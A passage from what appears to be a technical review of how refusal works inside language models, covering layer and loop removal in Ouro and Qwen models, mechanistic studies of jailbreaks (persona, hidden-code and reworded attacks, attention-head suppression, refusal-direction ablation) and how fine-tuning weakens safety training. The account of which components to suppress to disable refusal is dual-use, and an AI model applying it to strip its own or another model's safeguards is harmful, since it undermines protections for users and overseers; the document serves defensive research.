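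### What is already present after one loop

Azizi and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream at the last prompt token and scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. The AUC was also at least 0.96 after one loop for the other two models they probed.

The refusal direction changed much more. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the direction computed after one loop had a cosine similarity of 0.486 with the full-depth direction, and the direction computed after two loops had a similarity of 0.910. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the one-loop similarity was already 0.842. That model also kept the most refusal, but three models are too few to establish a relationship between the two.

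Zhu and colleagues plotted harmful and harmless prompts along the directions in which Ouro-1.4B's activations vary most, and saw the two groups move apart over successive loops. This is compatible with a high probe AUC after one loop, because a probe can separate the groups along a direction with little variation, which such a plot would not show.

Azizi and colleagues argue from this evidence that the shallow model recognises harm but lacks the step that turns recognition into refusal. Their interventions support this more strongly in one model than in the other two. Removing the refusal direction at full depth cut refusal of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

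Adding the full-depth direction at one loop selectively increased refusal of harmful prompts only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Refusal rose from 32% to 91% on harmful prompts and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones, so the gap went from −0.17 to 0.22. A random direction of the same length also raised the gap, to −0.05, which is almost a third of the improvement. In the other two models, adding the direction increased refusal of both kinds of prompt by similar amounts. Removal therefore has a strong effect in a different model from the one in which addition restores the distinction.

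### Removing layers from ordinary models

To check whether any loss of depth has this effect, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two ordinary models with 28 layers each.

| Model | Layers removed | Refusal gap kept | Maths accuracy kept | Difference (95% interval) | Replies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 97.5% | 86.4% | +0.111 (−0.074 to +0.286) | 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 89.4% | 62.5% | +0.269 (+0.075 to +0.468) | 35% |
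| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1 | 81% | 51% | +0.297 (+0.062 to +0.568) | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 73% | 21% | +0.517 (+0.275 to +0.783) | 44% |

Here maths fails before refusal, the reverse of the result for Ouro. But the filter for broken replies may exaggerate the difference. The maths score covers all 120 problems and counts broken answers as wrong, while the refusal gap excludes broken replies. With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B has only 91 usable replies to harmful prompts. Refusals may also be overrepresented among these replies, because a one-sentence refusal has less room for repetition than a long answer.

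Results from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking suggest how large this effect could be. At one loop, the filter kept a similar share of its replies, 38%, and filtering moved the difference by 0.21 in refusal's favour. A shift of that size would account for most of the +0.269 in Qwen3-1.7B. When a single layer is removed from Qwen3-1.7B, the only setting where the filter removes few replies, the interval includes zero. The results for Qwen2.5 are stronger, though that model refuses 44.5% of harmless prompts even at full depth.

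The cuts being compared also differ greatly in size. Removing two of 28 layers takes away 7% of the stack, while going from four loops to one takes away 75% of Ouro's computation. The position of the removed layers matters too, but Azizi and colleagues report only how many they removed.

### When a shallow model only looks safe

Cutting Qwen3-1.7B down to seven layers reduced its harmful compliance from 0.089 to 0.047 without making the model safer. It wrote strings of invented words, which the judge labelled as refusals for both harmful and harmless prompts. The coherence filter missed much of this text because it checks for repetition, and random text need not repeat. The problem did show in the refusal gap, which fell to −0.041.

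Harmful compliance $H$ depends on both willingness and ability:

$$H = (1 - R)\,q$$

$R$ is the share of harmful prompts the model refuses, and $q$ is the share of the remaining replies that contain usable help. Harmful compliance is $(1 - R)q$, which is 9% for a model with $R = 0.9$ and $q = 0.9$. If removing depth lowers $R$ to 0.5 and $q$ to 0.1, harmful compliance falls to 5%, even though the model refuses far less often.

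This makes the early exits in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) hard to interpret. Najmuldeen and Mousavi froze two 32-layer LLaMA models and trained an extra block at layers 15, 18 and 21 to match the full model's predictions on ordinary text. They then measured compliance with harmful requests under an attack, using 50 prompts from each of two benchmarks. The table shows LLaMA3-8B's compliance on one of them, HarmBench, next to its scores on the MMLU exam and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

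| Exit layer | Harmful compliance | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 0.310 | 0.519 |
| 18 | 12% | 0.614 | 0.581 |
| 21 | 12% | 0.626 | 0.635 |
| 32 (full) | 28% | 0.621 | 0.792 |

At layer 15, the model's MMLU score is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, so its low compliance could easily be due to lost ability. The cause is less clear at layers 18 and 21, where the model matches its full-depth MMLU score but complies less than half as often. Its HellaSwag score at those layers is well below the full model's, so it may retain the knowledge to answer but generate text poorly. In LLaMA2-7B, both compliance and MMLU changed little between layer 15 and full depth, with compliance rising from 36% to 44% and MMLU from 0.369 to 0.409.

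Najmuldeen and Mousavi suggest that lost capability largely explains LLaMA3-8B's apparent safety, but they also argue that its scores are too good to dismiss the shallow exits as broken. Deciding between these explanations would require refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts and a check on coherence, and they report neither. They also describe the frozen models as both pretrained and safety-aligned, which leaves it unclear whether the models had safety training. If they had none, they would have refused little at any depth, so removing depth could not have reduced refusal much.

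Broken text could also explain why two studies of Ouro disagree. On attacked prompts, Wang and colleagues found that harmful compliance was lowest with one loop, while Azizi and colleagues, who filtered out broken text, found that it was highest with one loop. The two groups also tested different versions of the models and mostly different attacks, so the filter is only one possible explanation.

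### Why looped and ordinary models might differ

A refusal direction that settles late can't explain the reversal by itself, because Qwen3-1.7B has one too. Halfway through that model's layers, a probe for harm reached an AUC of 0.975, but the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.115 with the final refusal direction.

A more plausible explanation is that Ouro's early loops learned to write fluent text. During pretraining, Zhu and colleagues read a next-token prediction out after every loop and minimised

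$$\sum_{t} p(t)\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

for each token, where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction loss after loop $t$, $p(t)$ is the learned probability of stopping there, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of those probabilities. The entropy term discourages the model from putting all its weight on one loop, so each loop gets practice at producing output. An ordinary model's intermediate layers get no such practice, and removing layers damages its text almost at once.

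Removing depth also seems to weaken refusal in models that don't loop. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two existing methods that let Llama-3-8B-Instruct skip parts of its layers for individual tokens, using small trained components meant to preserve task performance. On one set of harmful prompts, the harmful-response rate rose from 8.3% to 41.7% with one method, FlexiDepth, and to 31.3% with the other. Part of this may be a general shift towards answering, since FlexiDepth also cut refusals of harmless prompts in the same benchmark from 21.9% to 5.5%. On XSTest, however, FlexiDepth raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4.4% to 12.0%.

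Li and Harris also restored skipped layers one at a time. Restoring a layer sometimes reduced harmful responses and sometimes increased them, so extra depth isn't always safer. Harm was detectable in intermediate layers, yet running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the reply was safe.

Perhaps a shallow route loses refusal first when it has learned to produce fluent text but not to refuse, and loses fluency first when it has had no training. This is conjecture, and the LLaMA exits don't fit it well, because they also learned to imitate the full model on ordinary text.

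When Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B to refuse at randomly chosen loops instead of only the last, its one-loop refusal gap was 0.399 instead of 0.118, so where refusal training applies clearly mattered in that experiment. This is only a partial test, because it is less certain that the same factor explains the released Ouro models. Zhu and colleagues list the fine-tuning data for those models as maths, code, science and chat, with no separate set of refusals, so the models may simply have learned a fragile habit of refusing from chat examples.

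### Consequences for the four hypotheses

The idea that refusal runs on short paths fits the Ouro results worst. The first loop makes every path of length one from the embedding available, yet at that depth Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has lost almost half of its refusal gap, even though it writes fluent text. In the two Qwen models, refusal survives the removal of more depth than maths ability does. This is consistent with the short-path idea, but the filter and the small samples make it weak evidence.

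The evidence for a single long chain is mixed. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, refusal fails before grade-school maths but not before competition maths. In the ordinary models, the order is reversed. Harm detection survives the loss of three-quarters of the computation, so at least that part of refusal doesn't need the full depth.

These results best support the two-stage hypothesis, which predicted that a probe would still detect harm after removing depth had shrunk the refusal gap. They don't show whether detection takes a short path, as the hypothesis also requires, because one loop of Ouro-1.4B contains 48 blocks. The probe's AUC of 0.967 could come from one head copying alarming words or from a chain through most of those blocks.

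The Ouro results in the table are also compatible with many parallel paths, but simple repetition can't fully explain them. All loops share the same weights, so a later loop can add something new only if earlier loops have changed its input. Any refusal the later loops add must therefore depend on paths that cross from one loop to the next.

A path that needs more than one loop could still be short. Suppose a head in layer 20 writes a harm signal, and the neuron that converts it into a refusal is in layer 10. Information moves only upwards within a loop, so the signal can't reach the neuron until the second loop. The path enters only two blocks, but running a single loop would cut it.

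## What attacks change along these routes

A jailbreak prompt leaves the model's weights and layers unchanged, so every block still runs, including those that compute refusal. The prompt can only change what the blocks add to the residual stream. A bypass route carries an answer to the output when the refusal blocks add too little or when other contributions outweigh theirs.

One explanation of jailbreaks is that they reweight routes the model already has. This assumes that refusal depends on certain routes, that an answer can reach the output by others, and that an attack shifts the balance between them without erasing the model's knowledge that the request is harmful. The explanation doesn't require the answer's routes to be shorter than refusal's, and showing that they are would take separate evidence.

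### What would confirm or refute each premise

If refusal depends on certain routes, weakening them should stop refusals, while weakening a random set of the same size should have little effect. Restoring them during a successful attack should bring refusal back. Refusal would not depend on these routes if attacks succeeded while the routes stayed at full strength and nothing else outweighed them.

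If a model can produce answers through other routes, it should still write competent answers with its refusal routes disabled. If disabling those routes also ruined its answers, refusing and answering would depend on the same computation.

If the claim about balance is right, an attack makes the refusal routes contribute less to the refusal log-odds, or makes the answer's routes contribute more to answering, while harm detection stays intact. If an attack instead reduces the harm signal to the level of a harmless request, the claim is wrong, at least for that attack.

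### Three ways for a refusal to fail

A crude model of the refusal log-odds $r$ helps to separate the possible causes:

$$r = gh - c$$

Here $h$ is the strength of the harm signal, $g$ is how strongly later layers convert it into a refusal signal, and $c$ is the pull towards answering. Suppose a plain harmful request has $h = 1$, $g = 8$ and $c = 3$. Then $r = 5$, and the model refuses. Three different changes can each bring $r$ down to −1:

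| Account | Change under attack | Harm signal $h$ | Refusal signal $gh$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection fails | $h$ falls to 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| The link to refusal fails | $g$ falls to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A competing drive outweighs refusal | $c$ rises to 9 | 1 | 8 |

The reply looks the same whether the cause is failed detection, a failed link or a competing drive, so only internal measurements can distinguish them. Reweighting covers the last two cases but not failed detection, because there the harm signal itself is gone.

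### Attention heads under attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, tested whether harm-related activity survives when refusal fails in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. From about 10,000 attacked prompts, they kept only those that succeeded where the model had refused the original request, which left 176 for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. They then compared how strongly each attention head up to the middle layers pushed towards refusal at the end of harmless, harmful and attacked prompts.

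| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, similar under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Respond to harm, weaker under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Respond to harm, stronger under attack | 17 | 19 |
| Attack success after suppressing the weakened heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| Attack success after suppressing random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

The last two rows come from plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused before the intervention. Suppressing eight of the weakened heads raised the success rate to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. The sample replies stayed coherent, although Yin, Han and Li didn't run a full set of capability tests. This is good evidence that refusal in these two models depends on a small group of heads. It doesn't show that real attacks work only by weakening them, and Yin, Han and Li don't claim it does.

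More than 60% of the weakened heads are in layers 0 to 3, but this is not evidence about path length. Yin, Han and Li scored the heads by tracing the refusal direction backwards from layer 12 or 14 through the heads of each layer. The procedure they describe leaves out skip connections, so an early head's score reflects only paths that go through attention in every layer in between. The suppression experiment does not restrict paths this way, so its effect could have travelled along short paths, long paths or both.

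Attacks weakened harm-related activity but did not eliminate it. Average activity along the refusal direction in the later heads was 28% lower under attack than on plain harmful requests in Llama-3, and 44% lower in Llama-2. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activity by another 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2. These are averages of absolute values, so activity against refusal counts the same as activity in favour of it.

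The strengthened heads may also be responding to the attack's wording rather than to the harmful request, which could account for some of the surviving activity. When Yin, Han and Li divided each head's score among the prompt's tokens, the tokens of the original request contributed similar amounts to the weakened and strengthened heads. The words added by the attack lowered the weakened heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' scores by about as much. Putting the same wording around harmless requests would help to separate the effect of the wording from that of the request.

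A detector that reads a wider set of internal activity gives further support. On one set of adversarial prompts, the detector scored 0.976 at separating harmful from harmless requests, where 1 is perfect, while Gemma-2B's own refusals scored 0.270. Gemma-2B's internal activity evidently contained information that its replies didn't use, though here too some of that information may be about the prompts' wording rather than their harmfulness.

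### Attacks that remove the harm signal

Other attacks do seem to make detection fail. *HARC* compared three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B, using separate directions for harm and refusal at layer 27. Persona attacks left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal, which matches a failed link between detection and refusal. Harmful requests hidden in code lost both signals and looked much like harmless ones, as they would if detection had failed.

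When requests were reworded, the harm signal disappeared but the refusal signal was active, and the model still answered. None of the three accounts predicts this result. A competing influence might have outweighed the refusal signal, or the projection at that layer may be a poor measure of the decision.

*HARC* also reports that the harm signal returns while the model writes its answer, strongly for persona and rewording attacks and moderately for code attacks. This suggests that the model detects harm in its own text even if it missed the harm in the prompt. But two choices in the method make the recovery look stronger. *HARC* built the harm direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so harmful text should score highly on it almost by definition. It also plotted each kind of attack at the reply token where its signal peaked.

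The refusal signal also returned, but the model continued answering. *HARC* attributes this to the signal returning too late to change the course set by the prompt.

### Restoring a refusal after an attack

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested what is enough to restore a refusal, whereas suppressing heads tests what is enough to stop one. They paired each successful jailbreak with the original request that the model had refused, and used sparse autoencoders to divide the residual stream at one layer into features. They then reset one feature at one token to its value from the refused run, worked out which change would help most next, and repeated this up to 20 times.

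Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct returned to the first token of its original refusal after about six changes on average. Gemma-3-27B did so after about nine, at layer 36 and above. In Llama's early layers, most changes were at the request's tokens, but by the middle layers they had shifted towards the template tokens after the request.

Changing only six features doesn't show that the route is short, because each feature can summarise everything the earlier blocks computed. The test also doesn't prove that the attack worked by altering those six features, because restoring either of two redundant signals would bring the refusal back. Kumar and Ahuja mostly identified refusals by the first token, which they acknowledge is sometimes misleading.

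In one persona attack on Llama, two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a feature that is active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that is active on harmless requests for code. The attack therefore seems to have partly suppressed the detection of harm and added a competing signal. At layer 3, restoring refusal required five changes, most of which weakened features linked to harmless text. The last change strengthened such a feature, and Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread what it represents.

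In an earlier study, models accurately represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. The harm signal may therefore usually survive a successful jailbreak, even if attacks like the hidden code are exceptions.

### Two disguised requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced why refusal failed in a single reply. They built attribution graphs for a direct request to make a bomb and for a disguised version that partly succeeded. On the direct request, features for "bomb" and "make" combined to activate features for making a bomb. These activated features for harmful requests, which promoted the opening "I" of a refusal.

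The disguised version left the model to assemble the dangerous word itself. Separate features promoted the pieces of the word, and nothing in the graph combined them before the model wrote it. Detection failed at first because the model had no internal representation of the whole word.

Even after the word appeared in the text, the two most relevant harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of the peak activation they had when the request was made directly. Artificially activating a feature for making a bomb at that point could cause an immediate refusal, but activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. The model apparently represented both the topic and the request for instructions but hadn't combined them, which is something attention does.

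After the model restated the request in its own words, the features for making a bomb rose to about 80% of their normal level, but the probability of switching to a refusal was still only about 5%. The model had initially failed to refuse because it did not detect the harm. Now it continued because its tendency to finish the explanation in a grammatical sentence was stronger than its tendency to refuse, and it refused only when it began the next sentence.

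The attribution graphs miss part of that last step because they leave out changes in where the heads attend. When the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence and froze the attention patterns, the model mostly refused directly. When they switched off the same features but let the attention patterns change in response, the model kept complying, so those changes must affect the outcome.

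Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined another disguised request, which the same model refused. They had expected something halfway between the direct request and the partly successful attack. Instead, the features for "bomb" led straight to the features for harmful requests, and features specific to making a bomb seemed to play no part. To check this, they used the same disguise for a harmless question about detecting bombs. The model answered the question when it was asked plainly but refused the disguised version, and its refusal wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives.

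This disguise therefore made refusal more likely. The visible chain is also one link shorter than the chain for the direct request, so refusals of similar requests can take different routes, but the number of links in an attribution graph doesn't measure path length. Tracing further back led mostly to error terms, and Chen and Lindsey could not identify the original cause. They speculate that the model learned during training to refuse similar-looking attacks, but found no direct evidence for this.

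### Routes that carry the answer

*Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues) identifies circuits in Llama-2-7B-chat that produce affirmative replies to jailbreak prompts. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports that attacks strengthen components that favour affirmative replies and weaken those that produce refusals, as the reweighting argument predicts. It also finds that the model's representations of attacked prompts move towards those of safe prompts, so detection may also weaken.

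*SABER* (Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2025) found that adding a connection across the middle layers lowered refusal while leaving the text fluent. This supports the premise that later layers can produce an answer without a normal refusal signal. But the result doesn't show that ordinary prompts use such a route, because the connection isn't part of the trained network and can give later layers a mixture of signals that no prompt would produce.

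Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, measured changes in path weights under attack. They paired 30 attack prompts with harmless prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat and defined the weight $A(p)$ of a path $p$ as the product of its edge weights. For the 20 strongest paths on each harmless prompt $x$, they averaged the relative change on the attack prompt $\tilde{x}$:

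$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde{x}) - A(p;x)|}{A(p;x)}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

The average correlated with attack success ($r = 0.461$, $p = 0.010$), but only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. On 500 further pairs, the score was always zero because the two prompts in each pair had no matching paths to compare. Wagle and colleagues switched off the three most prominent new features in each successful attack, but this did not restore refusal in any of the four.

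Even with more data, this score would be a poor test of reweighting. It compares an attack with a harmless prompt, but it should compare the attack with the same harmful request before the attack. It follows only paths that were already strong on the harmless prompt, so it would miss a new route, and it doesn't distinguish weakened paths from strengthened ones. It also depends on path length. If every edge loses a fifth of its weight, a three-edge path loses 49% and a ten-edge path loses 89%.

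We therefore still don't know whether attacks shift influence over refusal from long paths to short ones. The method described earlier, which splits the refusal log-odds among paths of different lengths, could test this by comparing the split for a refused request with the split for a disguised version that the model answers.

### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, treat an attack mathematically as a gradual change to the input embeddings $X$. They look for small changes that make the model answer instead of refuse while it still interprets the request as harmful.

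Let $Y$ be a direction in the final hidden state that favours answering, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of the whole network. The gradient $J^{\top}Y$ is then the input change that most quickly increases the tendency to answer. Their main assumption is that, near a harmful input, the model's interpretation of harm responds to small changes only within some subspace $U$. Removing the part of the gradient that lies in $U$ leaves the refusal-escape direction:

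$$R = P_{U^{\perp}}\big(J^{\top}Y\big)$$

If $R$ is zero, a small change can affect refusal only by changing how harmful the request seems to the model. Chen, Liu and Cao trace $U$ forwards through the network and $Y$ backwards, compare the two at every operation, and obtain an exact sum:

$$R = S_{\text{norm}} + S_{\text{attn}} + S_{\text{mlp}} + S_{\text{res}} + S_T$$

The terms come from normalisation, attention, MLPs, residual wiring and the output stage.

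Residual connections contribute to an attack's success when a block writes the harm signal into a coordinate that already holds other information. Suppose the residual stream is $(a, b)$, where $a$ is evidence of harm and $b$ is the tone of the request. A block copies $a$ into the second coordinate, and the skip connection preserves $b$, giving $(a, a+b)$. If the refusal score is the sum of the two coordinates, it equals $2a + b$. A request with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ scores 2, but changing $b$ to −3 lowers the score to −1 even though the evidence of harm is the same.

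Normalisation can contribute because a large addition elsewhere in the stream can shrink the refusal coordinate. The output-stage term is nonzero if the final choice also depends on something unrelated to harm, such as a demand for a particular format. This term is close to the competing drive $c$ in the crude model, while the others mostly affect the link $g$. Failed detection can't appear because the definition of $R$ excludes it.

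The mismatch arises at the output, but $S_T$ carries it back to the input through the Jacobian of every layer, summing over paths of all lengths. "Output stage" therefore doesn't imply a short or late path.

Chen, Liu and Cao also prove that safety and usefulness conflict under certain conditions. They assume that the relevant functions are real-analytic, so their values in any small region determine their values throughout the connected region around it. If attention and MLPs must cancel $R$ exactly on harmful inputs, that requirement also determines what they do on harmless inputs in the same connected region. No set of weights can then meet this requirement and also behave well on those harmless inputs, unless good behaviour there requires exactly the same function.

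They don't prove that real models meet this condition, and they note that reducing $R$ might be enough in practice. The theorem sets no minimum for $R$, because an analytic function can very closely approximate different targets in two separate regions.

Their experiments covered five models and five attack methods, with 100 pairs of refused and successful prompts for each combination. $R$ accounted for nearly all of the local shift from refusing to answering, and the output-stage term most consistently pointed the same way as the attack. But they defined $U$ as the gradient of the answer score at the original request, without measuring harm detection separately. $U$ is a single direction among many thousands, and removing one direction usually leaves a gradient almost unchanged, so $R$ would probably account for most of the shift whatever the model represented about harm.

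### One cause or several

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks can also make dissimilar classes less effective. They suggest that different attacks may exploit a common mechanism. Kumar and Ahuja argue instead for explaining each attack separately, because different attacks may alter different internal signals, and an attack that works for one kind of harmful request may fail for another.

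Both views could be right if different causes affect the same refusal coordinate. In the crude model, an attack that hides the harm by lowering $h$ to 0.25 and an attack that outweighs the harm by raising $c$ to 9 both leave $r$ at −1. Adding 2 to the refusal log-odds would stop either attack.

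## What safety training changes, and how to make refusal more durable

Safety training could create a new route to refusal or strengthen routes already in the pretrained model. The difference affects how durable refusal is. If training mostly strengthens an existing route, later training may be able to weaken it with a similarly small change.

### Refusals before safety training

Pretrained models refuse some harmful requests before anyone trains them to. A 2024 comparison found that the refusal directions from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B could cause and prevent refusals in the pretrained versions. An older Llama model gave less clear results.

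In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of pretrained models that produce these early refusals. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B refused 48%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. The search gave every MLP neuron an on-off switch. An optimiser then set the switches to find a group of neurons that would produce refusals with all the others off, and without which the model would produce harmful answers. Attention stayed on throughout.

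In each model, fewer than 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to refuse every harmful request in a dataset not used in the search. Without those neurons, the models refused none. On the HarmBench benchmark, switching them off raised harmful compliance from 33–48% to 88–91%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that pretrained models contain the components needed for refusal, but the search is a kind of training. The optimiser chose from an enormous number of neuron subsets and rewarded those that produced refusals, so it may have combined neurons that don't normally work together. Yu and colleagues report the circuits' refusal rates only for harmful requests, and a circuit that refused everything would also score 100%. Repeated searches on the same model found quite different circuits. Of the neurons that appeared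 in either of two circuits, only about a quarter appeared in both.

Variation between searches also makes it hard to tell how the refusal circuit changes during safety training. Yu and colleagues followed Llama-3-8B through its early training, starting each search from the previous circuit. The overlap between successive circuits fell from nearly 100% to 78%, and the overlap with the original circuit fell to about 60%. They interpret this as gradual drift in the refusal mechanism. But searches on an unchanged model can differ even more, so some of the drift may come from the search.

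Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared eight pretrained Llama and Qwen models (1 to 72 billion parameters) with their instruction-tuned versions. They identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In the two architectures they examined layer by layer, these neurons were concentrated in roughly the last tenth of the layers, both before and after fine-tuning. Changing the neurons' activity changed how often the instruction-tuned models refused, but in the pretrained models it mostly changed what the text was about. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives existing structure a new function.

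However, seven of the eight pretrained models refused about 20% of harmful prompts or fewer to begin with, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. The eighth, Qwen2.5-72B, did show a drop, from 35% to 21%, when the neurons were off. Ranking neurons by raw differences in activity also favours layers where activity is large, so the late clustering could appear in both versions even if they share little else.

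The two studies are consistent if pretraining gives a model the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and a weak habit of refusing, and safety training strengthens the link between that ability and refusal. In the crude model used earlier for attacks, $r = gh - c$, the harm signal $h$ would exist before safety training, and training would mainly raise $g$, which sets how strongly $h$ drives refusal.

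In a toy experiment, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models on two tasks that involved copying parts of a sequence, then trained them to refuse one of the tasks. Refusal came to run through whichever components had mattered most after pretraining. When both tasks relied on the same components, the models also tended to refuse the task they were still supposed to do.

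Further refusal training of chat models seems to change even less. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares the direction for refusing harmful requests with the direction for refusing unanswerable questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their highest cosine similarity across layers fell from 0.794 to 0.745 after extra training on both kinds of refusal. In the other two models, it changed by less than 0.04.

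### Which weights carry the change

Some of the earliest evidence that training bypasses unwanted abilities rather than removing them came from work on toxicity. In 2024, researchers used preference training to make GPT-2 less toxic and found that the weights promoting toxic words had hardly changed. The model had instead learned small shifts in its activations that avoided triggering those weights. The jet expansions of Llama-2-7B described earlier also suggest this, since safety training barely changed the probability of toxic word pairs on very short paths. The path from an unwanted answer to the output may therefore remain after training, where an attack or later fine-tuning could use it.

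Another 2024 study used pruning to estimate that the regions critical to safety contain about 3% of a model's parameters, according to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026). Azizi and colleagues note that removing those weights restored harmful compliance and left general performance intact. This small share doesn't imply a short path, because the weights could be spread across every layer.

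For each of two pairs of models, Zong and colleagues copied weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart with the same architecture but without that safety training. For each benchmark, they kept 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so copying every weight would produce 100% refusal and copying none would produce 0%.

| Safety-trained model | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
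|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | MLP | 63% | 57% | 90% |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | Attention | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B variant | MLP | 70% | 13% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B variant | Attention | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The MLP weights accounted for much more of the refusal than the attention weights, though these models also have at least four times as many weights in their MLPs as in their attention blocks. An MLP can't move information between tokens, so in the models with copied MLPs, the original attention weights must have brought the evidence of harm from the request to the last marker. Those weights had never received this safety training, so most of the refusal in these models could run through attention that was already there.

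However, the effects of the copied parts were not additive. On SGXSTest, the Llama variant's MLPs alone recovered 13% of refusals and its attention alone recovered none, so the other 87% needed both. Zong and colleagues also copied the MLPs in groups of four layers, each time adding the group that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but in five of them, adding another group at some point reduced refusal. A trained block evidently depends on what the blocks around it supply, as in the earlier example of a neuron that responds only when two inputs arrive together.

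Copying can also transfer over-refusal. Copying the RealSafe MLPs made the recipient refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while copying the attention weights made it refuse none.

The training objective influences which components matter for refusal. In a 2026 comparison, three pretrained models of 8 to 9 billion parameters were each trained on the same data in three ways: imitating replies, imitating replies with written reasoning, and learning from preferences. In all three models, plain imitation and preference training produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training on reasoning.

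The models also differed in which attacks worked on them. Plain imitation left Llama and Gemma most open to role-play and similar prompts, and the experimenters attribute this to a reliance on attention heads. That explanation is doubtful, because they describe the same Qwen circuits as dominated by MLPs in one place and by attention heads in another. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the broader idea, that safety training changes behaviour more than representations, as a hypothesis that may hold only for particular models and interventions. The evidence since 2024 supports the idea more often than not, but only in open models that are small by current standards.

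### Three kinds of durability

Refusal can be durable against prompts, reduced depth or later fine-tuning. A prompt changes only the activations, reducing depth removes blocks or loops, and fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps every block.

Success against one of these threats doesn't guarantee success against the others. In the earlier model, 20 blocks each add 1 to the refusal coordinate, and the model refuses when the total reaches 11. It still refuses with nine blocks missing. But if all 20 blocks read the same signal of harm, a prompt that suppresses that signal could stop them all from adding to the coordinate. Fine-tuning could also leave the 20 blocks untouched but halve later layers' response to the coordinate. A total of 20 would then have the effect of 10, and the model would comply.

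Fine-tuning after safety training can greatly weaken refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of a refusal opening in five models from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also weakened a model's safeguards.

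### Training at random depths

Azizi and colleagues tried to keep a recurrent-depth model refusing when it runs fewer loops. Ordinary safety training applies the loss to the output of the last loop, so nothing requires earlier loops to produce a sensible refusal. They instead pick one loop at random for each training example and apply the loss there.

Small additions to the weights of Ouro-1.4B were trained on 1,200 harmful prompts with refusals, 600 general instructions and 600 worked maths problems. The maths solutions kept the model from learning to answer everything in one line, which would have lowered its maths score for reasons unrelated to depth.

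| Loops run | Loss applied to | Refusal gap | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No extra training | 0.264 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 0.433 |
| 1 | Last loop | 0.118 | 98.3% | 86.5% | 0.317 |
| 1 | Random loop | 0.399 | 98.4% | 58.5% | 0.300 |
| 4 | No extra training | 0.737 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 0.783 |
| 4 | Last loop | 0.741 | 97.7% | 23.6% | 0.800 |
| 4 | Random loop | 0.797 | 97.3% | 17.6% | 0.783 |

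At one loop, both kinds of training make the model refuse nearly every harmful request, but they differ in how many harmless requests it also refuses. Random-loop training gives the larger gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, yet the model still refuses well over half of the harmless ones, so a one-loop version would be of little practical use. The result is better at two loops, where the gap is 0.701 and the model refuses 27.5% of harmless requests.

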